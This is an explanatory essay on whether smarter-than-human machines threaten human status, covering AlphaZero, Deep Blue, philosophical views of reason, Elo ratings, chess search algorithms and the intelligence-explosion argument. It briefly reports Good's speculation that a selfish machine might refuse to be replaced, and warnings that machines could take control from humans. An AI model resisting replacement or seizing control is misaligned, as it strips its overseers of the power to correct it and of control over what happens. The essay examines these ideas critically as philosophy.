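# Do machines more intelligent than humans threaten human status? The argument and the case of AlphaZero

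## What surpassing humans means, and what status is at stake

Many people believe that intelligence gives humans a special standing in the world. No other animal writes laws or proves theorems. On that view, a machine more intelligent than humans would threaten that standing. People who argue that such machines are coming often cite AlphaZero, a program that the Google-owned company DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program of the day.

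How much that win matters for human status depends on what "surpass" and "status" mean. People use both words in several ways, often within one paragraph.

### The argument in three steps

Put as plainly as possible, the worry is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human status rests on humans being the most intelligent beings.
2. Machines surpass humans in intelligence, or will do so.
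3. So humans have lost their status, or will lose it.

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher came close to this argument in *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. They wrote that people have treated reason as their main way of explaining the world since the Enlightenment, and that AI is now "obviating the primacy of human reason". They cited AlphaZero first as evidence, then an antibiotic that MIT researchers had found with the help of AI. They concluded that humans need to redefine their role, and called for a national commission to work on it, but they did not take the argument's third step.

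AlphaZero is relevant only to the second premise, because a chess result is evidence about what a machine can do. Whether human status depends on being the most intelligent is a question about value. Someone who thinks it depends on having a soul, or on being able to suffer, can accept all of AlphaZero's wins without changing their view. AlphaZero did seem to be stronger evidence for the second premise than earlier chess computers were. Sam Ginn, a researcher at Stanford's AI laboratory, told The Ringer (2018) that people could once attribute a computer's wins to speed and capacity and deny that it was smarter than they were, but he thought AlphaZero was "bordering on creativity".

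The first premise also has a weakness. "Most intelligent" is a rank, and a person can lose a rank without changing, as the tallest guest at a party does when someone taller arrives. If human status depends on being intelligent, rather than on being the most intelligent, a more intelligent machine does not threaten it and the conclusion does not follow. The argument therefore needs status to depend on rank, but the philosophers behind the first premise mostly did not offer a ranking.

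### Where the first premise comes from

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked what the function of a human being is, as one might ask about the function of a carpenter or an eye. He proceeded by elimination, ruling out growth and nutrition because plants have them too, and perception because horses and oxen also perceive. That left the active life of the part of the soul that has reason, and he concluded that a good human life consists in living that life well. The elimination works only if reason is unique to humans, but it doesn't require humans to reason better than anything else. Even a machine that reasoned rather badly would therefore upset it, because reason would then be something humans share, like growth and perception.

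In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a perfect mechanical copy of a person from a real one. He argued that the copy might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but could never arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence, which the dullest human being can do. It might also do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, because reason is "an universal instrument" while a mechanism needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action. He already had the example of a clock, which measures time more exactly than anyone can, though nobody credits it with a mind.

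Descartes's language test has held up poorly, because language models now give apt answers on almost any subject, which he thought no machine would ever do. His point about clocks has held up better, but he went too far in taking the uneven skills of animals as proof that they have no reason at all. Human skills are uneven too, and a chess grandmaster may cook very badly.

Descartes did not rank minds. Earlier in the same book, he wrote that reason "alone makes us men" and that he preferred to believe it complete in every person. He acknowledged that people differ in quickness of wit and in memory, and wished he had more of both. Skill at chess seems to belong with quickness and memory.

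Immanuel Kant tied human dignity to rational nature, by which he meant the capacity for morality rather than cleverness. He opens *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) by saying that intelligence and wit are good in many respects but can become very bad when the will that uses them is bad. Later he gives skill a market value, the kind of worth for which one can find an equivalent. Dignity has no equivalent, and he reserves it for morality and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He grounds dignity in autonomy, the ability to lay down moral laws for oneself and act on them. In his lectures of 1784, quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), he said that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, and that "Reason is merely a means".

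Kant's kind of status bears on the first premise because it has no degrees and isn't limited to humans. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, everyone who has moral capacities has this status equally, however far they have developed them. Kant also extended it to any rational being, so a machine that really was a moral agent would have dignity too, and humans would have as much of it as before.

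So the philosophical tradition supports the claim that reason sets humans apart, or that moral agency gives them worth. The idea that humans must be the most intelligent probably comes more from human power than from philosophy, since humans rule the other animals largely by outwitting them.

### Four things "status" can mean

**Distinctiveness** means having an ability that no other kind of being has. The only Portuguese speaker in a village loses it when a second moves in, even if the newcomer isn't fluent. The first speaker still speaks Portuguese as well as before. According to a writer at Robohub, a robotics website, people have coped with such losses by changing what they consider the mark of humanity. They changed it from reason to the use of symbols after finding that animals think and that humans are less rational than they had hoped.

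Some experimental evidence suggests that people faced with a capable machine redefine what sets humans apart before they give up the distinction. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the researchers Monin and Santoro had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits such as personality and morality as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did. Participants gave these ratings straight after reading one article, so the effect may not last.

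A being's **moral status** is how much its interests count, for its own sake, in deciding what is right. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out that if it depended on degree of intelligence, more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent people. Hardly anyone accepts that, and hospitals don't consider patients' intelligence when giving emergency care.

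**Position of control** is the power of humans, as a species, to decide what happens on Earth. A dog's owner has a similar power over the dog, deciding where it lives and what it eats. Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, used gorillas as an example. Humans and gorillas descend from the same ancestors, but the human line grew much larger brains and took over the world. A machine built to outsmart humans might likewise push them aside. The comparison illustrates well that intelligence can bring power. It is weaker as a forecast, because the ancestors of humans had no say in what their descendants became, while the builders of AI have some.

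**Worth of achievement** is the value of a human accomplishment once a machine can do the same thing better. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, warned in 2024 that AI may rob people of their awe at human creativity. A writer on the blog noeticengines answered that trains have outrun people since the age of steam, yet crowds still come to watch sprinters. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* provides a similar example from diving, where the records are 331 feet for a swimmer without equipment, 702 feet with fins, weights and inflatable bags, and the deepest point of the sea in a machine. The dive by machine does not take away the value of the other two. The blogger granted, however, that being surpassed in intelligence hurts more than being surpassed in speed, because people have long regarded intelligence as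 their best quality.

Humans could lose one of these and keep another. A seven-year-old usually counts as having full moral status, yet adults decide a great deal for her. Humanity might be in much the same position if considerate machines ruled it. Humans could also lose control while remaining distinctive. According to *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world, which they might do without human features such as consciousness or a sense of humour. Conversely, chess programs may have made a master's title somewhat less prestigious, but people can still switch them off.

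The experiments in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggest that the public feels these threats separately. Participants watched a video of a speaker arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have minds saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness (an average rating of 5.06 against 4.08), yet expected to be more comfortable around robots. The two groups' ratings of the threat to safety (4.21 against 4.33) and to jobs (6.09 against 6.35) differed by no more than chance would explain. One flaw is that participants found the speaker more convincing in the video that denied robots minds. The ratings also measure how threatened people felt, not what they stood to lose.

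### Three things "surpass" can mean

The weakest claim is that a machine is better than humans at one task. This is superhuman performance, and it is old and common. The Scientific American piece, published days after AlphaGo's victory, argues that once someone can specify a task precisely, a device that does only that task will eventually beat a human, because humans are good at too many things to be the best at any one. A hand axe, for example, digs up roots better than a hand but can't hold a spear. When the piece appeared, computers had stored 13 trillion digits of pi, while the most a person had memorized was 70,000.

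A machine may also learn a task faster. MediaPost reported that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that trained without any human games, needed three days to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero passed the best chess program in four hours. But elapsed time overstates how well the machine learns, because AlphaZero played far more games in those hours than a person could play in a lifetime. A talented child takes longer but learns more from each game.

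The strongest claim is that a machine is better than humans at most tasks. That requires general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well at a wide range of different tasks, which is close to what Descartes meant by a universal instrument. AlphaZero does not have general intelligence. It is a narrow system, competent only at a small family of board games.

How far machines must surpass humans for the argument to work depends on which status is at stake. Superiority at one task is enough to threaten the worth of achievement, since a program that only plays chess may still spoil a chess champion's pride. Humans can lose their distinctiveness without being surpassed at all, since even a mediocre machine poet would end the human monopoly on poetry. To take control from humans, a machine would have to be better than them at most tasks, or at least at those that bring power, such as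 planning and persuasion. None of the three kinds of superiority affects moral status unless moral worth comes in degrees set by intelligence, and that view has the awkward consequence about killing.

AlphaZero's wins therefore bear most directly on the value of human chess. They bear on human distinctiveness only if its play is creative. Inferring a loss of human control from them requires a further argument about what later machines will be able to do.

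### How chess measures strength

For the narrow claim, that a machine is better at one task, chess has an advantage over most human activities: its players have numbers. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, expresses playing strength in such a way that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

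E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For equal players *d* is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is one half. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E comes to 1/1.316, or about 76%. At 400 points it is 91%. The international chess federation works from a printed table; FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to it. In the regulations in force since March 2024, FIDE (2023) lists 0.76 for any lead between 198 and 206 points.

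That 76% is a share of the points, not of games won. Over a hundred games, it could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. Scientific American confused the two when it gave ratings of 3100 for the best program and around 2900 for the best human, and inferred that the program would win about 76% of the time. This is not a small error, because strong players often draw.

After each game, FIDE changes a player's rating by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for most players who have reached 2400. Such a player gains 2.4 points by beating someone rated 200 points lower and drops 7.6 by losing. A rating therefore sums up results against a particular pool of opponents. Chess programs mostly play other programs, so a 3100 on their list and a 2900 on FIDE's are not quite on the same scale. Even within FIDE's pool, ratings predict results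 only roughly. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, recalled his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014, in which results did not follow the official probabilities. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings below 2000, which compressed the lower part of the scale without changing stronger players' ratings.

The formula also uses only the results of games. Two players with the same rating may choose their moves in completely different ways, and one of them may be unable to do anything except play the game.

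## 1950–1997: Chess as a test of thinking, up to Deep Blue

### Turing's reply to a fear

The worry that thinking machines would lower human standing is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician and founder of computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. He then went through the objections he expected.

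Turing called one objection to the idea of thinking machines "Heads in the Sand": the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that such machines are impossible. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought it affects most people who think about the question. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they are necessarily so, since then they could never lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking highly and tend to base human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection substantial enough to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should seek it in the transmigration of souls.

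Turing's reply is a fair answer to the objection, because something can be dreadful and still be true. But someone who accepts that machines can think may still fear that they will take control from humans, and the reply gives no reason to expect that they won't.

Turing also described critics who grant that a machine can do everything mentioned so far, but insist that it will never do some further thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He observed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things rarely impresses such critics, because they find any mechanical method "really rather base".

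### Why chess became the test

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave several reasons for starting with chess. The game has exact rules and an exact goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. A good chess machine would therefore force them either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Half a century later, some people accepted that machines could think, and others narrowed the concept.

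Culture also influenced the choice of chess. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985, told Cowen in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that chess had been a mark of unique intelligence for centuries, while the founders of computer science knew little about Go or shogi.

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further than Shannon, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. That follows only if playing chess well requires the abilities people use for it, which nobody had shown. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty. In 1996 he said he had failed to foresee how much chess programs would rely on brute force.

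### How a classical chess program chooses a move

In principle a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such lines, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop searching early and estimate which side is ahead.

Shannon sketched a formula for the estimate. It gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White has an extra knight (+3), Black has two extra pawns (−2), and White has one more weak pawn than Black (−0.5) and five more legal moves (+0.5). The position is then worth +1 to White.

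The program then looks ahead on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax, because White picks the maximum and Black the minimum. In the smallest useful example, White has two moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Black's reply | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | +1 |
| A | second | +3 |
| B | first | −5 |
| B | second | +9 |

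Move B could lead to the best result, but Black would not allow it. Black would answer B with the reply worth −5 and A with the reply worth +1, so White plays A.

Shannon described two ways of applying this to real chess. The first, type A, follows every line to a fixed depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side requires roughly a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond. A fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. The second, type B, follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet, and skips lines that look pointless. This is closer to how people play. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered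 only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Shannon and most early programmers preferred type B. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type A programs became stronger from the 1970s because of faster computers and more efficient algorithms.

The most important of those algorithms was alpha-beta search, which several people, including Newell and Simon, invented independently, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In the example, suppose the program has calculated that A is worth +1. It then examines B, where Black's first reply gives −5. B is therefore worth at most −5, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program can skip the fourth position. It still chooses the same move as full minimax, after looking at three positions instead of four.

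The number of evaluations alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. A program that started with B would have to evaluate all four positions. If the program always examines the best move first, the saving grows with depth. With 30 legal moves in each position and three moves by each side, full minimax needs 30^6, or 729 million, evaluations, while alpha-beta needs as few as 2 × 30^3 − 1, or 53,999.

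A classical chess engine searches through possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions using features that people chose, such as weak pawns, each weighted by its importance. AlphaZero later learned its own way of evaluating positions and used a different search.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Deep Blue was a classical engine with a store of opening moves and endgames, running on hardware that IBM had built for it. In February 1996 it won a game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov.

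Kasparov took the loss badly. Weber (1997) reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves and said he was ashamed of how he had played it. He said he had lost heart because he was a human being and was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. He hinted at foul play, which IBM denied, and complained that the company would not show him records of the machine's calculations. He also promised to "tear it to pieces" in a fair contest, but IBM retired Deep Blue.

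The match was weaker evidence of superhuman performance than the headlines suggested. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that turned out to be drawn, because he assumed the machine had seen everything. If he had played on and drawn, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge et al., 2019) lists other complaints about fairness, including that Kasparov got tired and had no access to Deep Blue's earlier games. It concludes that no game allows a completely fair comparison between a human and a machine.

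But these doubts only affect the date when machines overtook the best human players. In 2003 Kasparov drew matches against two programs running on ordinary commercial servers. He told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that the competition was over by 2005 or 2006.

Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue changed more than once. After the 1996 match, he described one of its pawn sacrifices as "a wonderful and extremely human move" in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. In the 2024 interview with Doggers, he repeated the comparison but said that what had seemed a curse in 1997 now seemed a blessing, because he had been part of something unique.

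### Had intelligence lost, or had chess never needed it?

Some people concluded that a machine had beaten human intelligence itself. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) based this conclusion on the second game. Kasparov had steered that game into a closed position, where the two sides' pieces have little contact and calculation usually helps little. Deep Blue won anyway, and grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player. The essayist inferred that Deep Blue had passed Turing's test, if only for chess, by pure calculation. Since human thought also comes from neurons firing, the essayist argued, more computing power might produce a more general intelligence within decades, and self-awareness in perhaps a few centuries.

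The appeal to Turing is weak because his interrogator may ask about anything. The questions in his sample dialogue move from the metre of a sonnet to Mr Pickwick and Christmas. The comparison with neurons is better, but the match did not strengthen it. Deep Blue also gave no sign of being able to design better machines, the ability on which the statistician I. J. Good based his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion.

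Others concluded that chess had never required much intelligence. The best known of them was Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. By 1996 he had changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but had decided that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Music and literature now seemed different to him, because they deal with things like mortality and joy.

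In the same report, Simon said that Deep Blue did think, because it could recognize and discard useless possibilities. The philosopher John Searle said "baloney", compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, and held that human intelligence requires consciousness.

A few days after the 1997 match, the AI researcher McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison for the opposite purpose in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). In his view, anyone who denies that Deep Blue thinks about chess might as well deny that airplanes fly, on the grounds that their wings don't move like a bird's. He hardly disagreed with Hofstadter about what the machine did, but he was willing to call any process that gets the result "thinking", while Hofstadter used the word for a particular kind of process.

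### Correcting a test or moving the standard

Dropping a test because of an unwelcome result is sometimes right, though it can look like cheating. If a blood test for flu kept coming out positive in healthy people, doctors would stop using it.

Hofstadter's change of mind was of this kind. His published prediction had failed, and there was independent evidence that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It is much easier to believe that chess does not require general intelligence than that a machine unable to answer such questions has it. This conclusion does not diminish Kasparov. People learn chess with minds that they use for everything else, so their skill is some evidence of other abilities, whereas a machine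 may have only the skill.

McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, or at most a "little bit", on the grounds that it was narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. The objection that it only searched "blindly" is weaker, because any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. Because he is unaware of the comparisons, people call the result insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, people would see every laborious step and call it mechanical.

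Turing had noticed this attitude, and anyone who holds it consistently can never count a machine as intelligent, whatever it does. Kasparov's comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock comes close to it, since he denied that Deep Blue was intelligent mainly because it used brute force.

People also have a motive for moving the standard, though that doesn't make a particular revision wrong. Santoro and Monin, who ran the experiment with articles about AI and trees, wondered whether people would get used to the advances or keep finding new distinctions. One reasonable safeguard is to name the next standard in advance and keep to it. Hofstadter named a standard in advance when he chose music and literature. Machines can also meet McDermott's standard of breadth. Language models, which can discuss both chess and poetry, now meet much of it, so anyone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent because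 it was narrow should give them more credit.

The standard can also slip in the machine's favour. In *Why the Deep Blues?*, Lanier argued that when people call a computer intelligent, they have left out of the task whatever the computer cannot perceive, and that this happened to chess. He is partly right, since a match between two people also involves boredom, embarrassment and fear. But Kasparov's nerves did not help him in 1997, and counting them as part of the contest would hardly have made Deep Blue's win less real.

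Even when people are right to conclude that an ability does not require a human mind, this leaves fewer abilities that distinguish humans.

### What Kasparov would leave to humans

Kasparov came to believe that machines would help people concentrate on what is most human. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that machines had first taken over manual labour, which let people develop their minds. He argued that intelligent machines would now take over the "menial aspects of cognition" and leave people freer for curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. In a *Fortune* article, Kasparov (2017) added that no machine could ever find new directions for AI to explore.

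He reserved less for humans than this suggests. He told Mols, in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, that people can encode anything they know how to do, and that machines will eventually do it better. He even allowed that machines can be creative, judged by the result. He left humans mainly purpose, the choice of what to do and why. That choice has more to do with who is in control than with any special skill, and people could give it up without a machine taking it from them.

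He also expected experts to become operators of machines, as pilots work with an autopilot. Tournaments in which players could consult computers had taught him that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He was sure this was true in every field. In translation, for example, he thought machines would never reach 100% accuracy and people would correct the remaining errors. But human translators make mistakes too, so a person may not be able to correct the errors a machine makes.

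In excerpts published in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, August 2026), Kasparov still held that purposes, including bad ones, come from people. He said that machines amplify both good and evil, but that humans "still have a monopoly on evil".

*Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a post on a Cardiff University blog, named this outlook the "Kasparov Reply" and questioned it. The writer had found it attractive in 2017, when philosophy seemed safe from computers. By 2023 ChatGPT could answer a question about the nature of know-how well enough for a grade in the B range, and an AI-generated picture had won an art contest. The post argued that the most valuable things for humans to do had once largely overlapped with the things computers cannot do, but that nothing guarantees this will continue.

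The post allows that people may have reason to keep doing some things that machines can do. Kasparov had tended to treat the tasks that machines could take over as menial, so it was natural to think that people had little reason to keep doing them. If machines can also write philosophy, that inference fails, because writing philosophy may be worth a person's time even when a program does it well. People would then have to decide which tasks to hand over and which to keep, and the writer considers this a skill they need to practise.

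## From 1965: The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1950 Turing had little except consolation to offer people who feared thinking machines, but a year later he seemed more worried himself. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his warnings from the same year, that humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled" even if they could keep control of the machines by switching them off when necessary.

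Neither passage explains why machines would get so far ahead. I. J. Good gave a reason, which is that machines would design better machines.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then argued roughly as follows:

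1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
3. So it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied reasoning missing from the third step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But the machine is a better designer than people, so it could design a machine better than any they could, and therefore one better than itself.

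Good compared the machine with any one person, but designing a modern computer takes thousands of engineers. A machine could be cleverer than each of them and still be a worse designer than all of them together. People could run many copies of it, but then the argument depends on how well the copies work together. Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be, and most of the later dispute is about that.

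Good had already suggested in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than the ordinary baby. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought this might fail if a selfish machine did not want to replace itself with a better one, though people could let it improve itself instead. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, but he thought this was unlikely.

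Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too soon. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought someone would probably build one before the end of the century. He did better on design. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The wrong dates don't refute his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

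### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for what would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he accepted Good's reasoning and added a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

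Vinge also argued that people could not predict what would happen after the singularity. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that could do this much faster than humans would change the world as radically as humans changed it for other animals, and human models of the future would stop working. This argument is hard to reconcile with his own prediction that the human era would end shortly after the singularity, since that is also a prediction about what happens afterwards.

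He argued more convincingly that prevention would fail, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it merely ensures that someone else makes it first. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology has advanced at least exponentially since evolution began, because the more capable methods from one stage help to create the next. He counted Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing, and expected a sixth to follow when it ended. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) combined this trend with a plan to develop the software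 by reverse engineering the human brain.

Kurzweil's forecast could therefore come true even if no machine ever designed its successor. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. This would also affect human status differently, because the machines would leave behind only the people who declined to merge with them.

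A trend is weaker support than a mechanism, because trends often stop. Bess concluded in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if his figures are taken literally, with the rate of progress doubling in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's argument into a form that makes it easier to see what an opponent has to deny. In his version, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades:

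1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, soon after.
3. If there is that, there will be superintelligence, soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers used "superintelligence" to mean something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise of his argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. He did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. If machines lack the capacity to build better ones, for example, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails.

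Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments give more reason to think that human-level AI is possible than that it is near, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would really think. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that only appeared superintelligent would transform the world just as much.

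The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers pointed out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a more exact copy is not a more intelligent one. But if people reach human-level AI through machine learning, they can probably go further by improving the learning algorithm or extending the training. An opponent could reply that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped right at that limit.

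Chalmers argued for the third premise by repeating Good's step. If each system creates a significantly more intelligent one, enough steps lead to superintelligence. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation after the first is more than a hundred times as intelligent. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

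Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but noted that machines might also gain in speed. He quoted a version of this idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AIs do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take four years. Physical limits would stop it at some point. Speed is also a limited substitute for intelligence. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight, even if it ran very fast and had a thousand years of experience.

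The argument also does not require a general notion of intelligence. Chalmers showed that it needs only a capacity that improves the ability to create systems with more of that capacity, and that is linked to other abilities people care about. Programming might be such a capacity, since a better programmer may write a program that programs better still. Chess skill is not one, because a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. A program could therefore become vastly superhuman at chess without starting an explosion.

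### Why the conclusion depends on returns

A toy model shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence. Let *I* be the intelligence of the machines, starting at 1, and suppose they work on improving themselves. Their rate of growth, meaning how much *I* rises per unit of time *t*, then depends on *I* itself. Three assumptions give very different results:

| Rate of growth | *I* at time *t* | At *t* = 1 | At *t* = 10 |
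|---|---|---|---|
| √*I* | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.25 | 36 |
| *I* | e^*t* | about 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| *I*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | infinite | – |

More intelligent machines improve faster in all three cases. But machines four times as intelligent improve only twice as fast in the first case, and sixteen times as fast in the third. Early observations would hardly distinguish the three cases, because at *t* = ¼ the values are 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33.

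The model illustrates the dispute but doesn't settle it. The third assumption has to fail at some point, because no real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, and nobody knows whether any of the three would hold before then. It is also unclear what being 22,000 times as intelligent would mean. If we measured intelligence by the logarithm of *I*, the second case would show steady growth rather than an explosion. Chalmers acknowledged the problem and limited his argument to measures that match people's intuitive idea of intelligence.

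### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed ours by several orders of magnitude. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He thought the claim that such fast growth would continue was extraordinary and needed much better evidence than its defenders had given, since fast growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960, which assumed that past trends in world population growth would continue, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

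One reason growth might slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept adding people and money, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Having machines do the research would not remove this difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

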